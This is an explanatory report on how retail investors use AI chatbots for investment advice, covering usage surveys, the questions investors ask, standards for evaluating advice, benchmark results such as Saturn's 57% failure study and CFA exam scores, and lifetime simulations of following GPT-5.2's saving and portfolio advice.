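# Language models as investment advisers: the quality of their advice and its effects on retail investors

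## How retail investors use chatbots

Retail investors, who invest their own savings, now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why a share price fell, how much of their savings to hold in shares and, less often, what to buy. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are computer systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The quality of the answers and their effect on investors' wealth depend a lot on the kind of chatbot, the information it has about the investor, and the question asked.

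### How a model produces an answer

An LLM writes its answer one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of text well, then train it further on examples and ratings that push it toward useful replies. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

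A chatbot can look up facts only if its provider has attached a tool for that, such as web search or a feed of market prices. Without one, it answers a question about yesterday's share price from training text that is at least months old.

"All the text so far" includes more than the user's question, which is called the prompt. It also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider that comes before the question. A broker might use it to forbid recommendations of individual shares. Any data the user or the provider supplies, such as an uploaded statement or a list of account balances, is also included. Changing any of these changes the probabilities and may change the advice.

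*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how ChatGPT answers a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months, with and without access to the user's bank accounts. Without access, it gives generic tips, such as cutting takeout from five times a week to two. With access, it works from a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 of spending on dining between 1 February and 9 May, and proposes a cap of $450 a month.

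This answer, which OpenAI chose as an example for the launch page, is far more personal, but its arithmetic is wrong. Spending $1,620 over 98 days comes to about $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $50, not the $150 to $250 ChatGPT estimated. It also overstated the savings from the caps on shopping, transport and groceries. The whole plan would free up roughly $300 a month, compared with ChatGPT's total of about $705.

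### A small portfolio

A few investing terms come up constantly, and one example covers them. Suppose someone has $20,000:

| Holding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Index fund of shares from around the world | $10,000 |
| Shares in one company | $2,000 |
| Fund of government bonds | $5,000 |
| Savings account | $3,000 |

A share is part ownership of a company, and its price depends on what other people will pay for it. An index fund holds a whole market or segment in fixed proportions, usually at low cost. Bonds are loans to a government or company. This person has $12,000 of their $20,000 in financial assets in shares or share funds, which is an equity share of 60%.

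Diversification means spreading money so that no single failure does much damage. If the one company loses half its value, this investor loses $1,000, or 5% of the total. Had the whole $12,000 been in that company, the loss would be $6,000, or 30%. If a company that makes up 1% of the index fund loses half its value, the investor loses only $50. Diversification doesn't help much when all shares fall together. A 30% drop across the market would cost this investor $3,600 however many companies they owned, and the main protection against that is keeping a smaller part of the total in shares.

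### Four kinds of adviser

Chatbots compete with older sources of advice, and with each other.

| | Information about the client | Who pays | Does it trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot, offered for any use | What the user types, plus stored details and any accounts the user links | The user, by subscription; nobody directly on a free tier | Generally not |
| Embedded assistant, built into a bank, broker or wealth platform | Often the customer's accounts with that firm | The firm, which earns money from the customer's business | Depends on the firm, but the order button is in the same app |
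| Robo-adviser, which turns a questionnaire into a portfolio by fixed rules | Answers about goals, time horizon and risk tolerance (how much risk of loss the person will take) | The client, usually as a yearly percentage of the money | Often yes, automatically |
| Human adviser | Interviews and documents, sometimes years of acquaintance | The client through fees, or product sellers through commission | Often, with the client's consent |

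Alpha, the assistant in the US brokerage app Public, is an example of an embedded chatbot. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Alpha used OpenAI's GPT-4, connected to live market data, company filings, analyst ratings and news. Public set it up to help customers research shares, and it declined to give explicit advice.

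Alongside its survey of young investors, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, says that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but that tools set up specifically to give financial advice probably would be.

The rows of the table partly overlap, because human advisers use LLMs too. In Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), 40% of advisers reported that their firm was using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, where an adviser checks that a recommendation fits the client. So a client who avoids chatbots may still get advice that a model helped to write.

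### Linked accounts in late 2026

The bigger change in 2026 was to general-purpose chatbots, in the first row of the table. Until recently, they had only the information users typed in. In May, OpenAI began linking ChatGPT to users' financial accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, starting with US subscribers on the expensive Pro plan. On 2 October, it began extending the feature to free users in the US, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't make changes to the accounts. OpenAI says the product does not replace professional advice. It also says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions about money.

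Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version for paying US subscribers. Claude can read bank and card accounts but cannot move or invest money (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. The two linked-account products differ in a way that matters to investors, because Claude's cannot access investment holdings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*). It can work out that someone spends too much on restaurants, but not whether their pension is all in one company's shares, unless they mention it.

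Chatbots that can read a user's financial accounts still mostly cannot act on them, but this is starting to change. On 13 November OpenAI added a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents (versions that carry out tasks rather than only answering) make purchases for the user (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*). Shopping is very different from rebalancing a portfolio, but both require permission to spend the user's money.

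### How many investors use chatbots

Somewhere between an eighth and three quarters, depending on the question and on who answers it.

The highest figure for AI use, 73%, comes from a survey of wealthy investors. For HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 9,993 people in ten markets, each with at least $100,000 to invest, whether they used AI for finance and investment. Asked where their last investment idea came from, 32% named AI. Only 12% named AI as the most influential factor in their last investment decision, compared with 37% who named financial professionals and institutions. HSBC has a commercial interest in this result because it sells human advice to such investors, but the drop from 73% to 12% is too large to attribute to slanted presentation.

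(Self-reports get stranger when money comes up. In the same survey, 90% estimated that AI tools had influenced some portion of their returns over the past year. It's hard to see how most of them could know.)

Two British surveys suggest that estimates of AI use among investors depend heavily on the wording of the question. In June 2026 Opinium, working with the Investment Association, a trade body for fund managers, polled 836 investors within a representative sample of 2,000 adults. Opinium's *AI and Investing* reports that 54% had used AI for "information related to investing". A few months earlier, the asset manager Fidelity International had commissioned a survey of 13,000 retail investors across Europe and Asia Pacific. Opinium also ran that fieldwork, between 12 February and 11 March, according to Fidelity's *Four times AI tried to lead my finances astray*. International Adviser reported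 that 23% of the UK respondents were using generative AI to help with investment decisions. Some of the gap could reflect growth over the spring or differences between the samples, but most of it is probably because more people have looked something up with AI at least once than use it to help them decide.

Younger investors have higher figures than older ones in both surveys, although the questions were worded differently. Opinium's figure is 78% for investors aged 18 to 34 and 22% for the over-55s. Fidelity's figures for the same groups are 36% and 5%.

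Opinium also broke usage down by purpose, and the 54% looks less substantial in that breakdown because no single use exceeded 14%. Explaining financial terms, comparing options or platforms, and getting basic information about how investing works each reached that figure. Another 12% had used AI to sense-check a decision of their own, and 11% had used it for ideas on what to invest in. When asked about trust, 45% of investors said they trusted chatbots for investment guidance and 49% said they did not. Yet around six in ten would be comfortable letting AI choose where to invest their money, according to *Half of investors have used AI for investment advice, finds poll* (Jones, 2026), which reported on the same research. Those answers are difficult to reconcile, and a hypothetical question about comfort is easy to say yes to.

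*Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 49% of consumers worldwide had used AI to support savings and investment decisions. The figure is for consumers, not investors as the headline says, and because it covers savings decisions, it includes many people who own no shares.

The most careful of these surveys, and the oldest, is by Blankespoor and colleagues, who questioned 2,175 US-focused retail investors in 2024. About half came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and half were customers of the trading app Public. The survey found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Of those users, 41% did so "rarely" and only 32% did so at least weekly, which makes weekly users about 15% of everyone surveyed. The sample probably overrepresents keen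 users, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who fill in online surveys or trade through a phone app are comfortable with technology, and Public's customers already had a chatbot in the app.

All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Trading drops during ChatGPT outages, which provides a check on the figures that doesn't rely on self-reports.

### What they ask

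Investors mostly ask chatbots for explanations. Among the users in Blankespoor and colleagues' survey, 44% had asked a chatbot to explain or interpret something and 41% to define a financial term. Fewer had used one for harder tasks, such as calculating financial ratios (21%) or comparing companies or industries (14%). Far more had given a chatbot market data (42%) or news articles (40%) than companies' own documents. Fewer than 10% had used one on an annual report.

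In the Prolific half, 27% of users had asked for a recommendation on a financial decision. The Public half's version of the survey didn't include that option. Less financially sophisticated users, measured by how many finance and accounting courses they had taken, were more likely to ask for recommendations, while more sophisticated users leaned toward calculations, comparisons and company documents. This is worrying because the users asking for recommendations are the ones least equipped to spot a bad answer. When the researchers tried such requests themselves in 2024, the chatbots often referred them to professional analysts' price targets and ratings, so some of these users may have followed analysts without intending to.

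Surveys record what people remember asking. Public also handed over a random sample of 40,381 questions that customers had actually put to Alpha in mid-2024. The researchers sorted 1,500 by hand, used most of those to train a classifier, and let it label the rest. It agreed with the human labels about three quarters of the time, so small differences between categories don't mean much. After they removed incoherent questions, requests for help with the app and 2,999 requests for advice (which Alpha would not answer), 29,242 remained:

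| Task | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Explain or interpret ("How healthy are their margins?") | 47.5% |
| Find shares that meet some criterion | 27.8% |
| General view of a company | 8.6% |
| Company background | 4.9% |
| Summarise information | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 6.6% |

A request in the second row, such as "Show me some stocks at 52-week highs", is formally a search, but the reply is a list of things to buy, chosen by a criterion the investor may not have thought about much. Public's app also offers ready-made questions to tap on, so some of these habits may come from the app's design. The researchers excluded requests for advice, which made up about 9% of the coherent investing questions, a fair share given that the product refused to give advice.

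Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of questions in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covering 1.7 million stock-related queries sent to one of China's largest generative AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Two members of the team report in HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* that some 78% of queries involved putting information together, such as asking why something happened or how it would affect a company. Another 45% involved finding information and 39% involved general awareness of a company or the market, with some queries counted in more than one category. Only 3% asked for a summary, although summarising long documents is a widely expected use of these tools.

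CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* tracks how users' questions change over time. People typically start with simple questions, such as asking for a stock recommendation or how the market is doing. Those who continued tended to move on to financial statements, the effects of news and comparisons with competitors. This shift was most common among users who already knew some finance. Most users didn't continue, with 40% asking a single stock question and only 8.5% asking more than 20.

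Chatbots' answers seem to influence what users ask next and whether they continue. When an early answer mentioned return on equity, a company's profit relative to its shareholders' money, the user was more likely to bring it up later. Users may have learned from the answers, or those already interested in profitability may have received answers about it and kept asking. The researchers do not claim that anyone became a better investor. Users were also more likely to continue after short answers and after answers that had correctly predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. They were less likely to continue after long answers with many references, which gives chatbot designers a slightly worrying incentive to leave references out.

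The news, rather than chatbots, still seems to be what gets retail investors interested in a share. Queries rose around company announcements, but mostly in step with media coverage, and they peaked during trading hours. In a 2025 working-paper version, Ecker and colleagues also found that investors asked more about large companies and those already in the news, and linked the number of queries about a company to its recent performance.

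A share's price tended to do better on days when the platform's answers about it were more positive, especially if users had reacted well to the answers. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the model mostly reflects sentiment already in the market, so the pattern does not necessarily show that the chatbot predicts or moves prices. Wu allows, though, that investors who trust the answers and trade on them together might push the price up.

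## Setting a standard for good advice and checking the facts

Users of the Chinese platform tended to keep asking the chatbot questions when it had correctly predicted which way a share price would move. Whether the price moved as predicted is about the worst test of a single recommendation, though it is a natural way to judge investment advice. The better tests can give conflicting results for the same answer.

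### Five ways to mark one answer

Suppose a chatbot tells the investor with $20,000 and an equity share of 60% to move their $5,000 of government bonds into the index fund. This would raise their equity share to 85%. Is it good advice?

An evaluator can check the facts in an answer, such as whether shares have beaten bonds over long periods or whether the sale will trigger tax. Factual correctness is the easiest standard to apply, because two evaluators with the same rulebook will mostly agree and don't need to know much about the investor. But the advice can still be terrible even if every statement in it is true, for instance if the investor needs that $5,000 for a house deposit in March.

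The deposit would fail a suitability standard, which requires advice to fit the client's goals, circumstances and risk tolerance. Regulators in many countries hold human advisers to some version of this standard. Its weakness is that it rules out bad portfolios without identifying the best one. For a client who selects "medium risk", holding either 50% or 70% in shares could be suitable, so a chatbot that recommends either would pass.

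Economists can use life cycle theory, which describes how a household should save, spend and invest from first job to death, to identify a single best choice. The evaluator can then measure how far the advice departs from that choice and how much the difference costs the household. But the evaluator has to assume a lot about future returns and the person's attitude to risk, and anyone who disagrees with the result can dispute those assumptions.

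Comparing the chatbot with human advisers avoids most of that theory. Experienced advisers also know things that formulas leave out, such as which clients will panic and sell in a crash. But advisers disagree with one another, and some earn commission on what they recommend, so a chatbot could match them and still be wrong. The comparison is also becoming circular because many advice firms are adopting AI.

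The remaining standard is what happened to the money.

### Why later returns are a poor test

Suppose shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 18%. In about two years out of three, the return would be within 18 points of the average. Shares would do worse than cash in roughly four years out of ten, and over roughly a quarter of ten-year periods. A chatbot that recommends shares to someone who ought to hold them would therefore look wrong a year later about 40% of the time.

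Bad advice can look good for the same reason. Putting the whole $20,000 into one company is a mistake for almost anyone, but it can beat a sensible portfolio in a year when that company's stock does well.

More years of data make it easier to distinguish skill from luck, but only slowly. Suppose a chatbot's share picks have a true average lead over the index of 2 percentage points a year, and the lead varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 10 points. After *n* years, the standard error of the average lead is 10/√*n* points. By the usual threshold of two standard errors, a 2-point lead is distinguishable from luck once the standard error falls to 1 point, which takes 100 years.

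Pooling the returns of thousands of users doesn't solve the problem if they all held shares through the same rising market. Returns become informative when an evaluator compares many recommendations from many different periods with a fair benchmark. Even then, tests on past data can mislead in other ways.

### How much to hold in shares

The standard formula for the best equity share, which Robert Merton published in 1969, is short:

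equity share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Expected excess return is what shares should earn beyond cash, here 5%. Variance is volatility squared, here 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes uncertainty. For example, if a coin toss would add or remove 10% of someone's wealth, a person with risk aversion 4 would pay about 2% of their wealth to avoid it, and a person with risk aversion 2 about 1%.

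The formula comes from weighing gain against risk. Someone with a fraction *w* of their money in shares expects to gain 0.05*w*, and the variance of their portfolio is 0.0324*w*². The theory subtracts a penalty for risk from the gain, equal to half the variance times risk aversion. As *w* rises, the penalty grows faster than the gain, so the best *w* is the point where another dollar in shares would add equally to both. There, 0.05 = risk aversion × 0.0324 × *w*, and solving for *w* gives the formula.

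At risk aversion 4, the best share is 0.05 ÷ (4 × 0.0324), or about 39%. At risk aversion 2 it is about 77%. The expected return matters just as much, and nobody knows it with any precision:

| Risk aversion | Best share if shares beat cash by 5% | Best share if they beat it by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 46% |
| 3 | 51% | 31% |
| 4 | 39% | 23% |
| 6 | 26% | 15% |

No single equity share is right for every investor. With a 5% excess return, the investor's original 60% suits a risk aversion of about 2.6, and the chatbot's 85% suits about 1.8. A test that grades every answer against a single percentage mostly measures whether the chatbot's assumptions match the tester's.

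The same arithmetic shows that evaluators should worry about large errors in the allocation to shares and mostly ignore small ones. For someone with risk aversion of 4 and $20,000 to invest, holding ten percentage points too much in shares does about as much harm as a fee of $13 a year. Holding 60% instead of 39% is like a $60 annual fee, and holding 85% is like a $280 fee.

### Why the share falls with age

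The formula doesn't include age. Taken literally, it implies that a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same risk aversion should hold the same share, but age does affect the share through wages.

For most people, future pay is more like a bond than a share, since it arrives every month whatever the market does. A 30-year-old with $20,000 saved might have future pay worth $800,000 today. At risk aversion 4, the formula puts 39% of the combined $820,000 into shares, which is about $316,000. They have only $20,000 to invest, so all of it should go into shares. At 60, the same person might have $500,000 saved and $200,000 of pay still to come. The formula then puts $270,000 into shares, which is 39% of the total and 54% of savings. After the last payday, if they have no other income, 39% of their savings should be in shares.

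The case for holding more shares when young rests on wages. The popular reason, that the young have time to wait for a recovery, is weak because a longer wait also leaves room for more bad years. Unlike the popular reason, the wage argument implies that someone whose salary rises and falls with the stock market should hold fewer shares at every age, and that a retiree with a generous guaranteed pension can hold more.

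Chatbots seem to have learned the general pattern. In WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management says AI advice pushes people to save more, hold more shares and cut risk as they age, and that it "gets a lot of things right."

### Designing the test

An evaluator also has to decide which prompts to use. Invented profiles ("I am 35, earn $70,000 and have a medium risk tolerance") let the evaluator change one detail at a time and see how the advice changes. Real people leave out many of these details, so invented profiles can hide how the advice varies with the person writing the prompt. When Choukhmane's team had about 1,000 adults write their own prompts, those from more financially literate people drew advice that led to higher simulated wealth, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

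A test that asks a single question is easy to run and repeat, but it penalises a chatbot that would have asked for more information first. When the UK consumer organisation Which? asked five AI tools how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, its testers were ready to give a salary of £35,000 and a deposit of £10,000 if the tool asked. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, initially asked only for the salary.

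Chance also affects scores. A model that answers a question correctly three times in five gets either full marks or nothing for it in a single run. Repeating each question fixes this but doesn't make up for having few questions. On 15 questions marked right or wrong, a chatbot that would score 60% in the long run will often score anywhere from 47% to 73%.

Marking can also go wrong. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports an early FCA test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, wrote simple definitions of financial terms such as "annuity". FCA staff gave over 90% of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5. Automated measures of quality barely correlated with the staff's ratings, partly because one of them gave higher scores to definitions closer to the original, and so would penalise a better one.

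In the FCA's other pilot, people chose a savings account with help from either a web page of questions and answers or a chatbot that offered only preset questions. Those with only the chatbot made worse choices, so accurate text does not guarantee a good decision.

### The 57% study

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI models get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, tested 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings.

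Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn ran each question five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers, and left one retired model out of the headline figures. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

| | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Paid models | 49% |
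| Free models | 63% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, paid) | 39% |
| Best free model (ChatGPT-5.6 Luna) | 56% |
| Worst free model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 82% |
| Easiest questions (no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several tax rules and exact figures) | 88% |

Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of the time on the hard questions, and some models failed 99% of the time, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

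More than half of the failures were omissions, so "wrong" describes many of them only loosely. Of the failed answers, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Other kinds of failure made up about a quarter of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or three to four in every hundred answers. That is far lower than the overall failure rate of 57%, but still alarming in a tool that people consult about their pensions.

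*AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (金融界, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, in a way that could have cost a user £17,500. In another test, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell said clients were already asking some advisers whether odd suggestions from AI had done any damage.

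Saturn's customers compete with chatbots, so the company gains when chatbots look unreliable. Randall reports no pass rate for human advisers on the same questions, and many would probably fail under all-or-nothing marking. The topics Randall lists, which include student loans, mortgages and inheritance tax, concern the rules around people's money more than what to invest it in. The study is decent evidence that chatbots leave things out and struggle with British tax, but weak evidence about their advice on portfolios.

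### Other tests of everyday questions

Which? reached a similar verdict in 2026 with a much smaller test. It put 15 common personal finance questions to free versions of five tools, and its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and four other qualities. Accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These are average marks, so they can't be compared with Saturn's pass rates. With so few questions, the ranking may also be due to chance.

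The individual errors are more useful than the scores. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Answers were often written for an American user unless the question mentioned the UK. Several answers to a request for investment tips left out the risks, or the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with web search on.

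In a September 2025 test described in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit. An ISA is a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake. ChatGPT and Copilot did not, and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. Fact-checking the statements in an answer can miss this kind of failure, because the false statement was in the question.

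Chatbots that are now outdated also made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In a 2025 test, Grok added $3,700 of rent to $200 of utilities and got $4,900, according to Futurism's *Accounting Error*. Newer models rarely get such a sum wrong, but OpenAI's own launch example for linked accounts in 2026 had a badly wrong savings estimate.

Results on textbook questions are more mixed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write 199 multiple-choice questions from a personal finance textbook. It kept only the hard ones, because the easy and medium ones were too simple to show differences between models. The best model's reported error rate was about 50%. That is hard to reconcile with the scores by topic, which are near perfect on core subjects and uneven on tax planning, so the overall figure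 deserves little weight. Saturn's results also showed models having trouble with tax.

### Professional exams and analysts' work

On exams, the models look like a different technology. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, which many investment professionals hold, has three levels. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 mock exam questions. These are some of the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

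| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64% | 48% | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 93% | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97% | 92% | 80% | 92% |

The researchers set the pass marks at 70% for Level I, 60% for Level II and an average of 63% across the two halves of Level III. The first two levels also required a minimum score in every topic. GPT-3.5 failed all three levels, and GPT-4 failed Level III by about a point. All six of the newer reasoning models in the study passed all three levels, and stronger models have since replaced them.

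The scores for written answers are less reliable than the rest because another model, o4-mini, marked them, and automated markers tend to favour long answers. The top models did worst in ethics, where they got roughly a fifth of the Level II questions wrong.

Scores drop again when a model has to find its own material. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard and Krishnan, 2025) tested models on 537 expert-written research questions that required recent US company filings, and the best models struggled to get half of them right. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on a revised version of the test in November 2026, at 69.5%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. Each test cost $4.83 to run, which is surely more than a provider spends on a free user's question.

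GPT-5 scored highest on *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), a benchmark built from real users' data, with an average of 61.5%. The best finance-specialised model scored 35.7%, lower than a general model of the same size.

### Why exam success and wrong answers coexist

Part of the gap arises because Patel and colleagues mostly tested flagship models, while many consumers use free ones, and the free models Saturn tested failed more often. But this difference can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.1 passed all three CFA levels, and a later model in the same line, Claude Opus 5, still failed 39% of Saturn's questions.

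Differences in marking explain much of the gap between models' results on CFA questions and on Saturn's. On a multiple-choice CFA question, a model only has to choose the right answer from three options, and guessing earns 33% on average. Saturn's questions were open-ended, and an answer failed if it missed one required item. If an answer needs eight separate items and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce all eight only 43% of the time, which happens to be Saturn's average pass rate. A model can therefore get most of the required items right and still fail more often than it passes. This is probably also why the easiest questions had a failure rate of 46%.

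Exam questions also include every fact the candidate needs and usually contain no false ones. A person asking about a pension may not say which country they live in, or may get their tax allowance wrong.

Answers also differ in how long they stay true. The mathematics of bonds is the same in every country and every year, and a model can learn it thoroughly from its training text. Tax rates, allowances and savings rates change, and old web pages that quote the previous figures stay online. Web search should help, but the University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind when searching* describes a test of 2,878 questions on 480 companies' annual reports in which models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it.

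Investors' own questions range from one kind to the other. Asking what happens to a bond fund when interest rates rise is close to a CFA Level I question, and investors mostly ask for explanations like this. Asking how much to pay into a pension before the tax year ends is closer to Saturn's hard questions. Models answer both in the same fluent, authoritative tone, as Randall notes of Saturn's results, so an investor who moves from the first kind to the second gets no warning that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

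## Does the recommended portfolio suit the investor?

A model that gets pension rules wrong can still put together a decent portfolio, because the standard advice has changed little in decades. That advice is to own a wide range of shares through cheap funds, with enough bonds and cash to limit the risk. Fitting the portfolio to a particular person is harder.

### Early tests with invented investors

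Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, asked GPT-4 for retirement portfolios for four invented Americans. To get specific products out of the model, they had to ask what "a typical financial advisor" would recommend and promise not to treat the answer as personal advice. They gave the same details to a robo-adviser from a US firm that managed over $50 billion. These are the equity shares they reported for three of the investors:

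| Investor | GPT-4 | Robo-adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, 40 years to invest, high risk tolerance | 90% | 90% |
| Aged 30, 40 years to invest, low risk tolerance | 40% | 55% |
| Aged 60, 5 years to invest, high risk tolerance | 63% | 39% |

GPT-4's portfolios varied more with the investor's risk tolerance than the robo-adviser's did, and less with the time the investor had left to invest. GPT-4 also put too much in the investor's own country, a tendency called home bias. In its portfolio for the young investor with a high risk tolerance, 78% of the shares were American, compared with 50% in the robo-adviser's portfolio and about 60% in the world market.

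On past prices from December 2016 to May 2023, GPT-4's portfolios performed about as well as the robo-adviser's after adjusting for risk. But GPT-4's training text ran to September 2021, so it included information about most of that period.

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 32 models and 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. The models generally took the important differences into account. Larger models did so more than smaller ones, and general models more than fine-tuned ones (those given extra training for a narrower purpose). The recommended portfolios' past performance again matched that of professionally managed portfolios, and some home bias remained. Because most people's wages already depend on the home economy,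 this bias is a flaw, though a modest one.

### A lifetime of following the advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used prompts written by real people instead of invented profiles. They recruited 1,000 US adults through Prolific and kept 952 after removing AI-written and very vague responses. Each person wrote one prompt describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the requests 27. Only 34% of the descriptions gave a dollar amount.

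The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow a chatbot's advice for their whole lives. The simulated people start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their pay, job losses, taxes and investment returns follow US data. They can hold bonds, a diversified share fund, an individual share, and another risky asset that stands for things like crypto and gold. Every year, for each person, the simulation goes through the same steps:

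1. It draws a prompt at random from those written by respondents of similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaces the figures in the prompt, such as age, pay and savings, with the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when the team ran the analysis, answers in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for each asset.
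5. The simulation draws the year's pay, job changes and market returns, and the new balances go into next year's prompt.

The model has no memory of its earlier advice.

In one example, a simulated 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved, about a quarter of it in shares. The prompt drawn for this person came from a 25-year-old who struggled to justify spending, wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. GPT-5.2 advised keeping an emergency fund, investing 15–25% of pay in broad index funds, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN". GPT-5 Mini turned this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for the share fund and $5,400 for bonds. A year later, the simulated person had $43,310, with 45% in shares.

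The bond figure looks like a mistake. It equals twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the suggested fun money, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have counted money for going out as savings. If this happened often, the simulation would overstate how much GPT-5.2 tells people to save. It probably doesn't affect the main results much, because the researchers got very similar spending and equity shares over the life cycle when they had GPT-5.2 give the dollar amounts itself.

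### Where the advice agrees with theory

The simulated people followed the main points of life cycle theory more closely than the survey respondents had on their own. A third of respondents owned no shares, and the average equity allocation was around 30%. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares. Equity allocations averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45.

Almost all of that money went into diversified funds. By retirement about 35% of the simulated people held some individual shares and about half held something like crypto or gold, but these holdings averaged only 2–3% of their owners' wealth.

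Savings also improved in the simulation, where almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than that. GPT-5.2 stressed emergency funds, mentioning ready cash in 84% of its answers, though only 6% of respondents had brought it up.

The model also adjusted its advice sensibly to what people wrote. When a prompt mentioned inflation or a possible recession, the model recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and an equity share about 2 points lower. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, it recommended a saving rate about 10 points lower, which is appropriate because people who can't pay their bills have little to save.

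Much of the improvement comes from following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to respondents' actual finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average equity share by about 5. Few people will follow a chatbot's advice every year from age 22 to 89, so these smaller numbers are a better guide to the effect one conversation could have. Even these numbers assume that the person acts on the advice.

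### Where it departs from theory

GPT-5.2 advises people to save a very large share of their money. The researchers worked out which preferences would make its advice optimal, including the discount factor, which is the weight a person puts on spending a year from now compared with spending today. It is normally a little below 1, because people prefer to have things sooner. The advice implied a discount factor of 1.034, which compounds over 30 years as if a 30-year-old cared about 2.7 times as much about spending at 60 as about spending now. The implied risk aversion, 5.3, was unremarkable.

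Choukhmane and colleagues charitably suggest that a high savings target may lead people to save roughly the right amount, because they tend to fall short of their targets. That could be true, but the simulated people follow the advice exactly and so live too frugally.

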